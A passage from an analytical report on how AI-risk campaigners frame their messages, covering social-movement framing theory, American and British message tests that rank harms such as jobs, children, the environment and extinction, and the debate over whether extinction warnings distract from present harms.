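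Bridging links a group with people who already share its view but have no connection with it. A campaign for AI testing might find a parents' association that has wanted limits on technology companies for years and invite it to sign a joint letter. Benford and Snow suspect that bridging is among the most common of the four. It takes staff and patience, though, and *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that almost no major AI safety organisation has done any coalition-building. Until recently, PauseAI was the only exception the writer knew of.

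Groups amplify a frame by making a value their audience already holds more vivid. When the Future of Life Institute objected that AI developers had never asked humanity for permission, it drew on the common belief that people who bear a risk should have a say in it. Benford and Snow's examples include the slogan "Homeless, Not Helpless" and white separatists who presented themselves in terms of love, pride and heritage to shed the stigma of white supremacy. The separatists' case suggests that a frame can fit an audience's values well and still be dishonest.

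Extension widens the cause itself to include things the audience cares about. The Waging Nonviolence article on AI safety opens with lost jobs, biased systems and surveillance before mentioning superintelligent AI that outpaces human control. Readers drawn in by concern about jobs may keep reading about the other risks. But studies of other movements found that extension set off quarrels about ideological purity and turf. Extension also hurts the credibility of an organisation founded to prevent extinction. If it talks about children, its message matters to more people, but a journalist can ask whether it cares about children or is using them to get attention.

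Transformation is the most ambitious of the four, because the audience has to give up an old understanding. White studied a Black feminist collective that used FBI statistics and social science research to try to overturn myths about rape. People worried about loss of control have to persuade the public that an AI system can pursue goals of its own, when most products the public owns are tools. Experts disagree about this too. The AI professionals Anthis and colleagues interviewed held views of AI ranging from ordinary software to something like a human colleague. A campaigner who has to change how people understand AI before the warning makes sense has a much longer job than one who needs only an introduction to the parents' association.

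### Two AI frames, scored

The scores below rate two hypothetical messages from 0 (poor) to 2 (good) on each part of the theory, for a voter with a teenage child and a legislator on a committee that deals with national security. In the first message, scientists and company chiefs tell the public that firms are building machines smarter than any person, and that everyone could die if nobody learns to control them. In the second, bereaved parents say that firms are selling chatbots that befriend children and have encouraged some to harm themselves.

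| Part | Extinction: voter | Children: voter | Extinction: legislator | Children: legislator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Fit with events | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Standing of speakers | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Central values | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Everyday experience | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Familiar stories | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 6 | 11 | 8 | 9 |

The extinction frame loses a point for consistency with both audiences because some of the people warning of extinction are building AI themselves. The voter can't point to anything that looks like the beginning of extinction, but the legislator has been briefed on what AI systems do in tests, such as proposing new biochemical weapons. The scientists get full marks for standing because of their expertise. The parents get 1 for standing because they know what happened to their own children but can't say how often it happens or why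 the software behaves as it does.

A teenager's safety shapes a voter's daily life far more than the question of human survival does. She sees her son talking to his phone at night, and she already knows the story of a company that sold something harmful to young people. She knows the extinction story from films. The legislator sits on a committee that exists to prevent catastrophes that haven't happened yet, so extinction is central to the work and planning for it is fairly ordinary. Films are less useful in a committee room, and the best available story there, the nuclear arms treaty, is an imperfect comparison because it concerns weapons that governments owned. The legislator cares about children too, but another committee is responsible for their safety.

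The theory predicts that the children frame will win easily with the parent, 11 to 6, and narrowly with the legislator, 9 to 8. A voter without children would probably score the children frame a point lower on both values and everyday experience, which cuts its lead from the parent's five points to three. A different scorer could easily move any of these numbers by a point, which would not change the parent's preference but might change the legislator's. The safest prediction is therefore that the children frame's advantage shrinks as the audience moves from parents to security specialists.

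Resonance may also be the wrong thing to measure in a legislature. Polletta and Chen point out that institutions control the form of a claim as well as judging its content. A judge may expect women who allege discrimination to tell their own stories, even when no individual story could prove the kind of discrimination at issue. Committee hearings also have customary forms, such as a mother testifying about her son's death. Nobody has lost a relative to human extinction, so campaigners have to send a scientist with an estimate, and a legislator who fully believes the scientist may still have nothing to show colleagues or constituents.

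Benford and Snow describe credibility and relative salience as interacting but give no rule for combining them, so their published theory doesn't always determine which of two frames should resonate more. The voter gives the extinction frame 3 out of 6 on each. A dull, well-documented harm, such as software that misreads customs forms, might score 6 for credibility and 1 for salience. If the scores are added, the customs frame ranks higher, by 7 to 6. If they are multiplied, on the reasoning that a message fails when people find it either incredible or irrelevant, the extinction frame ranks higher, by 9 to 6.

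Message tests broadly support the parent's column. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI risk communication for public mobilization* reports that jobs and children ranked highest and existential risk lowest among 1,063 respondents. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, cites a British trial in which extinction scored 14 out of 100. But anyone scoring these frames in late 2026 can look up such results first, and may well find reasons to give extinction a 0.

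### Working backwards from success

The main objection to framing theory is that its explanations of success tend to be circular. Benford, who helped create the theory, argued in *An Insider's Critique of the Social Movement Framing Perspective* (1997) that researchers tended to start with a successful movement, look up the frames its activists had used, and conclude that those frames had caused the success. They rarely studied frames that failed. Three years later, Benford and Snow found the same fault in studies of contests between rival frames, which offered little explanation beyond the tautology that the winners had used the most resonant ones.

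An analyst can nearly always explain afterwards why a frame resonated, because resonance has six parts to choose from. Suppose a bill to protect children from chatbots passes and a bill on extinction fails. The analyst could say that the children frame resonated because it matched parents' everyday experience. Had the extinction bill passed instead, the analyst could have pointed to the scientists' expertise and the familiar films. If a coin toss decided which of two frames did better on each part, the frame whose bill passed would do better on at least one part 63 times out of 64.

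A frame can also become dominant for reasons that have nothing to do with its audience's values. Valocchi studied how the American civil rights movement came to adopt its language of rights and integration. He concluded that the outcome depended on who controlled the funding, which organisations political elites favoured and which they repressed, rather than on cultural resonance. If a few large donors pay for AI campaigns, their preferred frame could become the most common one without persuading many people.

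Benford also complained that researchers mostly interviewed leaders and read what organisations published, then wrote as if leaders could recruit people simply by using the right rhetoric. They had named a great many frames but explained little about how any of them worked. They had also left out emotion, so that activists appeared as "Spock-like beings". Benford included himself in this criticism. A critic of the 1986 paper had noticed that its material was full of hate, joy, suffering and hope, none of which appeared in its theory.

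The neglect of emotion matters for AI. The Centre for Future Generations lists "mortality avoidance", the tendency to turn away from thoughts of death, among the barriers to extinction messages. None of the six parts covers this. A listener could find a message credible, important and familiar, and still change the subject because it was unbearable. Giorgi (2017), in *The Mind and Heart of Resonance*, addresses this gap by separating cognitive resonance, an appeal to what people believe and understand, from emotional resonance, an appeal to their feelings and aspirations.

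Polletta and Chen also doubt some of the theory's practical advice. Researchers had asserted that clear, consistent frames with an obvious adversary work best but had hardly tested this claim, and good stories often depend on ambiguity. Vagueness may also have helped the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction attract signatures, although signing a statement takes much less commitment than joining a movement.

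### Evidence that doesn't assume the answer

Defenders of the theory can reply that circularity is a fault in the studies rather than the theory. The definition of everyday experience doesn't include success, so researchers can score a frame on it without knowing how the frame fared. Some researchers have compared frames that worked with frames that didn't. McCammon found that American states were more likely to have women's suffrage organisations where campaigners argued that women would bring special womanly skills to politics. The argument that women were citizens just like men had no such effect. McCammon's explanation is that this argument challenged traditional beliefs of the time.

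Ketelaars (2016), in *What Strikes the Responsive Chord?*, surveyed protesters at 29 street demonstrations in Belgium, the Netherlands and Britain between 2009 and 2012. Ketelaars and her colleagues broke the organisers' leaflets into 583 claims and judged, among other things, whether each problem or solution touched the daily lives of the people it addressed. They then compared the claims with what 5,495 participants had written about why they came, who was to blame and what should happen. They measured resonance as the number of participants who gave the organisers' reason as their own.

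On average, 13 percent of participants mentioned a claim about daily life, compared with 7 percent for a more remote claim. When organisers blamed a specific culprit, such as a named minister or party, 35 percent of participants did too, compared with 22 percent for broad groups such as "banks" and 13 percent for abstract causes such as "the economic system". Blame isn't one of the six parts of resonance, but the result supports the claim that a clear adversary helps. It also suggests that fewer people will blame "the race" for AI than will blame a named company.

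Some causes start at a disadvantage because fewer of their claims concern daily life. About 61 percent of the claims in leaflets against austerity did, compared with 18 percent in environmental leaflets. Each additional claim in a leaflet also lowered the rate at which people mentioned any one claim by about 4 percent, so a leaflet with 25 claims would get under half as many mentions per claim as one with five. Campaigners who extend their frame to cover every harm AI might do should expect people to remember less of each.

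Everyone in the study had already decided to protest, so it can't show that daily-life claims recruit people who would otherwise have stayed at home. It also can't rule out that participants held these views before they saw a leaflet. The sample consisted of fairly successful, peaceful demonstrations, so it does little to address Benford's complaint that researchers neglect failed framing efforts.

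### Resonance as solving a problem

In *A Theory of Resonance* (2017), the sociologists Terence McDonnell, Christopher Bail and Iddo Tavory argue that a message resonates when it helps people work out a problem they are facing. They reject the idea that the fit between a message and its audience exists before anyone hears the message. A message that perfectly matches what someone already thinks may do nothing, because it leaves nothing to work out. A message too far from what the person knows won't help either.

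A mother whose son talks to a chatbot at night may feel uneasy but be unable to say why, since he is at home, safe and apparently cheerful. If she then reads that companies design such products to keep users talking, she has an explanation for her unease, and she may repeat it to her sister. A neighbour whose children have left home may read the same article, agree with all of it, and forget it by the evening.

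On McDonnell, Bail and Tavory's account, the extinction frame could do much better with some people than its low scores suggest. A programmer who has watched AI take over most of her work may be wondering where this ends, and a warning about loss of control offers an answer. The same warning would have meant little to her before her work changed. The frame's success would therefore depend on when people hear it, whereas scores based on the audience's values and stories would change slowly.

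The account is more realistic about how people take up ideas, but it is harder to test. Researchers who can find a suitable problem after every success are still reasoning in a circle. To avoid this, they have to ask people what puzzles them before showing them any message. Sociologists still disagree about whether to keep the metaphor of resonance, and *The revival of “resonance” in cultural sociology* (2025) assesses its strengths and limits across several schools of thought.

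### Scoring frames before the results are in

Researchers can avoid circular reasoning by rating the frames before they know which ones resonate. They would write a set of messages about AI, choose an audience and give the messages to raters who haven't seen any results. The rules would need to be plain enough for strangers to reach similar scores. Gamson asked in the 1970s whether frame analysis could be taught to a "conscientious clod", and at least one part of the theory meets that standard. When Ketelaars and a colleague judged whether claims concerned daily life, their agreement reached 0.84 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

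Before running a survey experiment, the researchers would also have to decide whether to add the scores or multiply them, and publish the ranking they expect. The experiment should include a control group that reads nothing about AI, and it should test more than two messages. A prediction that a message about children will beat one about extinction has an even chance of being right by luck, but six messages can be ranked in 720 ways, so a correct forecast of the whole order would be hard to dismiss.

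A ranking still wouldn't show which of the six parts made a frame resonate. To find out, an experimenter could give several groups the same extinction warning and change one thing at a time, adding a comparison with a well-known film in one version and a named engineer who has resigned in another. If films help and hurt in the ways described above, readers of the film version should understand the warning more quickly and believe it less than readers of the unaltered one. If they understand it no faster and believe it just as much, the theory's prediction, made before the experiment, was wrong.

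There are too few legislators for most such experiments, but researchers could publish ratings for a list of AI bills when a session opens and check at the end which ones got a hearing. One session would supply perhaps a few dozen bills, and party control would explain much of what happened to them.

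## Which AI harms move the public in message tests

Campaigners choosing which AI harm to lead with can draw on two main message tests, one American and one British. Extinction came last in both. Jobs came first in the American test but well down the list in the British one, where the environment came first by a wide margin.

### Eighteen messages in America

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) ranked 18 messages about AI by asking 1,063 American adults to choose among them on 20 and 21 October 2025. The team came from the campaign agency Blue State, the Centre for Future Generations, and the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public over AI risk. They openly want a popular movement for AI regulation, but they also say that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so the result went against their own experience.

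This MaxDiff test was meant to find out what would make people sign a petition or contact a representative. It used 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. The team kept the messages close in length so that none would win because it contained more. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each showing four messages chosen at random.

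Messages about jobs had the highest average score, and those about children also did very well. The three messages about children scored similarly, which suggests that the theme works regardless of wording. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Respondents tended to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling, and existential risk had the lowest average score.

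Each theme had only three messages, so one unpopular message could lower its average a lot. Respondents disliked the mental health message "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore", and without it the theme's average rose to zero, in the middle of the list. Extinction's low score may likewise be partly due to the particular three sentences the team wrote.

The results also varied by group. Women favoured the messages about children more than men did. People aged 25 to 34 responded most to inequality, and messages about weapons did best among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Existential risk ranked last or second to last of the six themes in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24, so the paper's abstract overstates the result when it calls existential risk the worst theme "across all demographics".

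### What a last place means

Each respondent saw 60 messages, counting repeats, so the survey showed 63,780 messages in total, or each of the 18 about 3,540 times. A message's score is its best picks minus its worst picks, divided by the number of times it was shown. If a jobs message got 1,300 best picks and 600 worst picks, its score would be 700 divided by 3,540, or about 0.20. An extinction message with those picks reversed would score −0.20, and a message that people picked at random would get about 885 of each and score about zero.

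MaxDiff only compares messages with one another, so a negative score doesn't necessarily mean that a message put people off. The invented figures below show how many people in 100 would sign a petition after reading each message, in two scenarios.

| Message read | Signers in world A | Signers in world B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 |
| Jobs | 15 | 7 |
| Children | 14 | 6 |
| Extinction | 11 | 2 |

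Respondents who judge their own reactions accurately could rank jobs first and extinction last even if the extinction message more than doubled the number of signatures. They could also give that ranking if the message drove away more than half of the people who would have signed anyway. Trippenbach and colleagues had no control group that read no message, so their data fit either case. A ranking alone therefore doesn't support their conclusion that existential risk "is not an effective theme for engaging the public".

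The ranking is still useful to a campaigner who can afford one leaflet and wants to reach as many people as possible, but less useful to an organiser who needs a small number of very committed people. If one American adult in 20 found extinction more compelling than anything else on the list, they would make up only about 53 of the 1,063 respondents and hardly affect the average. Nationally, they would number about 13 million, far more than any AI protest group has ever recruited.

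### What people already worry about

Seismic had run a larger survey in June 2025, with about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Sixty percent of respondents were concerned about AI's effect on human relationships and 57 percent about its effect on jobs. Among parents, 52 percent worried about their child befriending an AI and 69 percent about their child having a romantic relationship with one. Only 31 percent of respondents were confident that AI would benefit humanity. Yet AI itself ranked low as a public problem, below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

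Trippenbach and colleagues suggest this combination arises because people see AI as one part of a system that isn't working for them. Women and people on lower incomes were more worried about AI than respondents in general. Other research has found that poorer people also tend to trust institutions less. If they are right, messages about jobs do well partly because they are about who benefits from the economy, with AI as the latest example. But the survey can't show that distrust of institutions causes worry about AI.

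The team also looked for the people who would be easiest to mobilise. Respondents placed themselves between two opposing statements on each of 15 questions, and the team used clustering software to sort them into 20 groups with similar answers. Two groups interested the team most because their members were worried about AI and tended to vote, protest or sign petitions.

People in one group, the Tech-Positive Urbanites, use AI avidly but are twice as likely as the average respondent to say that it could soon do almost everything in their job. People in the other, the World Guardians, are a little older and better off. They don't think their own jobs are in much danger, but they worry about future generations, and 57 percent worry about AI making decisions in war. They might listen to a warning about an AI catastrophe if it were linked to a catastrophe they already fear.

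Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to win attention by talking about jobs and children, then press for rules that would also help against larger dangers. A public outcry over chatbots and suicide could lead to safety tests before release, independent audits and legal liability for companies, which might also protect against systems capable of much greater harm. They admit that this might not happen. A legislature could respond to the same outcry with age limits and parental controls and do nothing more.

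### A British trial with a different winner

Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, ran the British test. In a funding proposal on Manifund, a website where donors fund projects, its director wrote that AI campaigners had almost no research on how to turn concern into participation. The lab proposed experiments in Britain and the United States, with about 1,600 people in all and eight groups in each country. The trial it ran in March 2026 was larger but covered only Britain.

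A preregistered trial randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms of AI, then measured their willingness to act. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, environmental harm scored 100 on the trial's index of willingness, job loss 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. The lab that ran the trial gives the same order, without the numbers, in Truthout's *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Spreading Globally*. It says that it tested 11 arguments, including surveillance and biased algorithms, and that extinction came last.

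The top score is exactly 100, which suggests that the lab set the strongest harm at 100 and scored the others relative to it. The scores are not percentages of people. If zero on the index means no change, extinction had about one seventh the effect of the environment, but the index doesn't show how large either effect was. If reading about the environment raised willingness by 20 points on some underlying scale, reading about extinction raised it by about 3, and if the environment raised it by 5, extinction raised it by less than 1.

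Testing 11 arguments also limits the trial's precision. Split equally, its 3,467 people would form groups of about 315. If a quarter of people would sign a petition, chance alone could easily make two groups of that size differ by up to seven percentage points. The gap between the scores of 100 and 14 is probably real, but harms with close scores might well change places in a repeat of the trial.

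More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end. This is better evidence of action than a stated intention, but the figure covers everyone in the trial, so we can't tell from it which harm produced the most signatures. Signatures may not have followed the index, judging by a later trial from the same lab. *Messaging strategies to inspire public support for the right to protest* (Ostarek, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) tested five ways of defending protest rights on about 3,500 British adults. Three of the five made people more willing to act, but only one changed what they did, raising the share who clicked through to a real petition or a tool for contacting their MP by two percentage points.

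The lab found that anger was the emotion most closely tied to willingness to act on AI, ahead of fear and anxiety. People were also more willing to act when they thought the harm was happening now and when they were concerned for others. The lab randomly assigned arguments but not emotions, so anger may not have caused the willingness to act. Someone who was already angry at technology companies would probably report more of both, whatever argument they read. The finding is consistent with the behaviour of Belgian, Dutch and British protesters, who repeated an organiser's claims about blame more often when those claims had a specific target. A data centre gives readers specific targets for their anger, such as its owner, location and planning application.

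Social Change Lab has ties to the climate movement. Its founder worked with the protest group Extinction Rebellion, its recent funders include the Climate Emergency Fund, and the lab argues in its article that the trial should "concentrate the minds of climate organizers and funders". These ties don't make the result wrong, and preregistration makes it harder to adjust an analysis to favor a preferred harm. But the lab chose the wording of each argument, and people who know the climate movement well may write better arguments about the environment.

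### Why jobs won one test and not the other

The American list contained no message about the environment, which might have been a strong competitor to jobs there too. Gallup found that 71 percent of Americans would oppose an AI data centre in their area, mostly for environmental reasons, compared with 53 percent who would oppose a nuclear power plant. Ramakrishnan and Sanders (2026), in *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental impact of AI*, report that 53 percent of Americans were very or extremely concerned about it. Abel Brodeur of the University of Ottawa reports an online experiment in which negative messages about AI's environmental impact raised support for regulation. But none of these studies compared the environment with jobs.

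The absence of a competing message explains why jobs ranked first in America, but not why they scored only 58 in Britain. Differences between the countries may be part of the reason. Trippenbach and colleagues think that inflation and living costs made job loss feel immediate to Americans in late 2025. Many Americans, unlike British workers, also lose their health insurance when they lose their jobs. But the researchers measured different things in the two countries, and that alone could have produced the whole difference.

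In the American test, people compared messages and said which was most compelling. In the British trial, researchers compared randomly assigned groups who had read different arguments, so the scores reflect the effect of reading them. The invented figures below, on a scale from 0 to 100, show how the same people could produce both results.

| Harm | Strength of feeling before reading | After reading | Added by reading |
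|---|---|---|---|
| Job loss | 60 | 65 | 5 |
| Environmental damage | 35 | 45 | 10 |
| Extinction | 20 | 22 | 2 |

If asked to choose the most compelling message, these participants would pick the one about jobs, the harm they feel most strongly about after reading. In a trial that measures how much reading a message adds to their concern, the environmental message would score highest and the jobs message half as high. According to the lab, job loss is the AI harm people most often mention unprompted, so most participants had probably heard the argument already. Far fewer will have known how much water and electricity a data centre uses.

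In American focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about losing work but rarely connected it to political action. They often thought it was up to them to retrain. A warehouse worker who thinks this way could sincerely rank the jobs message first, then sign up for a course instead of signing a petition. This is a reason to doubt that the winner of the American ranking would have produced the most action in the US.

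Harm to children is harder to compare, because the lab tested harm to relationships in general. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* argues that the relationships argument, which scored 38, would have scored higher if it had been about children and AI companions. This is plausible but untested. Some participants raised child safety themselves, and anger about children surged in their written answers in the week when the scandal over the Grok chatbot's sexualised images was at its height.

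Researchers could test whether country or measurement explains the difference over jobs by using the same messages, including one on the environment, in both countries. Half of each sample would rank the messages, and the other half would each read one message and then have the chance to sign something. If the jobs message ranked first in both countries but didn't get the most signatures in either, measurement would explain the difference.

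### Explaining one harm in different ways

The FrameWorks Institute, an American nonprofit that advises advocates on framing, tested different explanations of a single harm, biased AI. For *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), researchers surveyed 7,867 American adults in three waves between July 2022 and March 2023. Each wave was an experiment in which one group read no message, so the results can show whether a message worked at all, which the American ranking couldn't.

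The messages had small effects. One comparing AI to an echo of a biased society raised agreement that biased AI causes harm by 1.75 percent compared with the group that read nothing. A revised version, in which AI echoed the interests of powerful people, raised it by 6.5 percent. Agreement that AI doesn't need humans fell by roughly 4 to 6 percent after messages about the people who choose the data, write the programs and check the results.

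Some of these effects may be due to chance. The third wave tested 14 messages against five sets of questions. At the FrameWorks Institute's significance threshold, chance alone would produce three or four apparent successes in those 70 comparisons. But the rise from the plain echo to the version about power fits the British result on anger, since both suggest that it helps to say who is responsible.

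The institute also found that most people blame "bad actors" when AI does harm. They see the technology as objective and neutral, so they hold the person using it responsible and ignore the company that built it. This could help explain why the story of a chatbot encouraging a teenager to harm himself is such a strong message. No user did anything malicious, so the company is the obvious party to blame.

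One result is directly relevant to extinction. The institute recommends defining AI as a computer process that finds patterns in large amounts of data and isn't aware or conscious as humans are. In interviews and focus groups, this definition seemed to reassure people who had said that AI thinks for itself and might one day take over, and they began to talk about AI as something humans control. The institute counts this as a success, because people who have stopped worrying about a takeover can focus on bias.

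A campaigner worried about extinction would count the same result as a loss. The definition doesn't justify the reassurance either, because a system that plans, acts and pursues a badly chosen goal could be dangerous without being conscious. People's relief suggests they had thought the danger depended on the machine having a mind. The evidence for this relief is thin. It comes mainly from focus groups with 36 people, 100 interviews, and a pilot survey of 250 people that had no unexposed comparison group, since everyone read some definition.

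### Three explanations for extinction's weakness

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that extinction messages fail because people avoid thinking about death, misjudge exponential growth, and engage poorly with dangers unrelated to their own lives. Each explanation has support from research on other subjects, but the team acknowledge that they are inferring that it applies to AI and have no direct experimental evidence. Their survey didn't measure how much people thought about death, how fast they expected AI to improve, or whether they could picture themselves in any of the scenarios.

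The idea about death comes from terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people anxious, and that they defend themselves by dismissing the reminder or holding more tightly to their existing beliefs. If so, a slogan such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" would catch people's attention but lose it within moments.

The test results fit this explanation badly. Messages about weapons of mass destruction are also about mass death, and they did moderately well. In the focus groups, people discussing children kept returning to Sewell Setzer, 14, and Adam Raine, 16, who both killed themselves after long involvement with chatbots. Few subjects remind a parent of death more forcefully, yet the messages about children ranked near the top. Even if people push away thoughts of their own death more than thoughts of someone else's, parents should still find it bearable to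 think about extinction as a threat to their children.

People are also willing to discuss extinction from other causes. Rethink Priorities (2024), a research organisation, asked British adults to name the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years, without suggesting any. An estimated 58 percent named climate change, 42 percent nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction, 37 percent pandemics, and only 9 percent AI. Naming a cause in a survey is easier than dwelling on a vivid warning, but if fear of death were the main obstacle to discussing extinction from AI, it should hinder discussion of the other three causes too.

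Climate research gives another reason for doubt. Researchers writing on the website Resilience describe testing messages on more than 59,440 people in 63 countries. A bleak warning about drowned cities and worse to come was highly effective at getting people to share climate information online. Sharing a post takes little effort, and the same warning might not prompt harder kinds of action, but people didn't turn away from it.

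Misjudging exponential growth would make AI's dangers seem further off than they are. Suppose an AI system's abilities double every six months. After five years, or ten doublings, they are 1,024 times what they were at the start. Someone who expects each six months to add the same amount as the first would guess 11 times. A forecast that AI will be out of human control within a few years would sound like science fiction to that person, so they would dismiss the warning.

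This explains well why people might doubt the urgency of the problem, but it explains the ranking less well, because large job losses also depend on AI improving quickly, and jobs ranked first. Perhaps people can already see job losses beginning and don't need to extrapolate. A researcher could test whether the misjudgement matters by showing one group the growth calculation before the extinction message and seeing whether the message then did better. If it didn't, the misjudgement would be real but wouldn't explain why the message failed.

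The third explanation is the self-reference effect, people's tendency to remember information better when they can relate it to themselves. Almost everyone has had a job and been a teenager, but nobody has experienced an AI takeover or human extinction.

The American results contradict this explanation if it means that people respond to harms that threaten them personally. Respondents aged 65 and over with adult children responded most strongly to messages about jobs and children, although many had presumably retired and none had a small child at home. People without children ranked the children messages second. The British finding about concern for others fits these results better. If the explanation means that people respond to any harm they can connect with their own lives, it is consistent with the results, because grandparents can connect almost any harm with their grandchildren. But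 they could connect extinction with them too, so this broader version doesn't predict which harm will fail to move people.

The team explain the success of messages about children partly by the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. After the August 2025 coverage of Adam Raine's death, parents might overestimate how common such deaths are. Google searches for "AI suicide" jumped that month, and searches for "AI regulation" rose with them after years near zero. The Center for AI Safety's May 2023 statement had produced only a small peak in searches for "AI extinction".

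The searches show that people noticed, but not that anyone overestimated the risk, because neither the searches nor the message test measured how great people thought the risk was. People may simply have learned from the news that chatbots could do this, decided it was bad, and looked up what the government was doing about it.

A simpler explanation for the weakness of extinction messages is that many people don't think AI is likely to cause extinction. Someone who thinks there is a fair chance that AI will take her job and almost no chance that it will kill everyone can sensibly pick the jobs message, without any bias. The results from Rethink Priorities and the FrameWorks interviews both point this way, though the 91 percent who didn't name AI among their top three causes haven't necessarily ruled it out. If disbelief is the obstacle, campaigners would do better to explain how AI could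 cause extinction than to switch to other harms.

Researchers can test such explanations directly. Sinclair, Mann and Falk (2025), in *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, tested 17 interventions on 7,624 participants. The interventions targeted three possible obstacles to acting on climate change: people may find the threat irrelevant to them, find it distant, or think their actions make no difference. Interventions that stressed why the issue mattered to other people in the participants' lives did most to increase sharing of news articles. A similar study of AI could test whether the growth calculation, a named family, or a step-by-step account of how control is lost closes the gap with messages about jobs.

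### The Day After

In November 1983 about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear war and its effects on ordinary people in Kansas and Missouri. Trippenbach and colleagues cite it among films that raised the public importance of an issue. They also see that the example is awkward for their argument, because nuclear war, like an AI catastrophe today, was an existential threat that hadn't happened, and the film still seems to have moved people.

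They reply that nuclear war wasn't remote from experience. Atomic bombs had destroyed two cities, schoolchildren had seen the pictures, and millions of people alive in 1983 remembered the firebombed cities of the Second World War. People with such memories created the treaties and inspections of the 1950s and 1960s. Campaigners against nuclear weapons could therefore draw on something their audience already knew, which campaigners against AI extinction can't do.

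The reply is convincing about Hiroshima but less so about memories of the war, at least for the film's viewers. Any American under 38 in 1983 had been born after the war ended, and no city on the American mainland had been bombed during it. Most viewers knew about bombed cities from school and screens, much as people today know about rogue machines. But they also had proof that the weapon worked, which AI campaigners lack.

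The film also created some of the personal connection that, according to the reply, came from memory. It showed missiles over Kansas farms and followed a doctor, a farmer and their families. If a film can give an audience a personal connection to a war that never happened, the lack of such a connection to AI risk is partly due to how people have told the AI story. Trippenbach and colleagues observe that the best-known AI films feature killer robots and charismatic heroes. These characters don't resemble people the audience knows.

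The reply also doesn't support the idea that people avoid thoughts of death. Memories of real bombing should have made the film harder to watch, and by the team's theory, viewers had good reason to change the channel.

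## Whether leading with one risk hides another

In the message tests, messages about extinction won less public support than messages about jobs, children or the environment. Critics nevertheless worry that extinction warnings persuade at least politicians and journalists, and so draw attention away from people whom AI is already hurting. Researchers call this claim the distraction hypothesis. Some people who fear extinction worry, conversely, that leading with jobs or children to win more support could produce laws that do nothing about the danger they fear most.

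### The case that extinction talk distracts

In June 2023, the month after the heads of the leading AI companies signed the one-sentence statement on extinction, *Nature* published an editorial called *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. It argued that portraying AI as an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race to develop it, which brings technology companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. It also argued that when executives write the warnings, they and other technologists dominate the conversation and leave other communities out.

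*How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026), written for AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decision-making, makes a harsher version of the argument. In December 1953 American tobacco executives responded to evidence against smoking by agreeing to ask for more research, and other industries copied them. Kayser-Bril thinks AI executives found a new method, in which talk of a future catastrophe makes current harms look small and suggests that only the companies can control what they have built. Part of the evidence is the conduct of Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission. In September 2023 she repeated the extinction warning in a speech and seconds later praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed. Within months she was pushing to water down much of the EU's AI Act.

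The argument also depends on the psychological claim that fear of a catastrophe makes people worry less about smaller harms. BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024) puts this as a question: why worry about a biased algorithm when we face a robot apocalypse?

So the critics are making four claims, and some could be true while others are false:

- The risk of extinction is too speculative to deserve much attention.
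- People who hear about extinction care less about present harms.
- Legislators, funders and editors who take up extinction neglect present harms.
- AI companies gain from extinction talk.

### Whether the risk is too speculative

*Nature*'s editors contrasted "fearmongering narratives" with serious discussion of actual risks. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) replied that they had overlooked a basic rule of risk management, that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Huw Price, a philosopher, helped found a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, so he is not neutral in this dispute.

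Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers at the company that supplied the booster seals had warned that the seals could fail in cold weather, but managers overruled them under pressure from NASA. NASA's management said it aimed for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the risk at about one in 100. For AI, Price suggests commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in every 10 million flights as a very crude upper limit.

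This rule requires much stronger evidence to set the extinction risk aside than to look into it. Emergency doctors follow it when they treat many chest pains as possible heart attacks, knowing that most are something else.

Price would rely on experts so that people can't demand attention just by inventing a big enough disaster, and many AI experts don't consider the risk tiny. In one survey, the median machine learning researcher gave a 5 percent chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as human extinction. A sceptic who thinks it 90 percent likely that such estimates are worthless and the true risk is zero is still left with a 0.5 percent chance, or one in 200.

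Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, object that numbers like these make speculation look precise. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that almost none considered the chips, money and politics that AI development depends on. That is a fair reason to distrust any particular estimate. But they also conclude that policymakers needn't give the risk priority, which doesn't follow, because weak papers about a danger are not evidence that it is small.

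Price's argument doesn't settle whether talk of extinction distracts from other risks, because a risk can deserve attention and still take it away from others. Price says regulators should deal with both kinds of risk together, partly because today's decisions about AI will limit later choices. Whether they manage to do so depends on how people and institutions behave.

### What extinction headlines do to readers

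*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments that tested the psychological claim directly, with 10,800 people on Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

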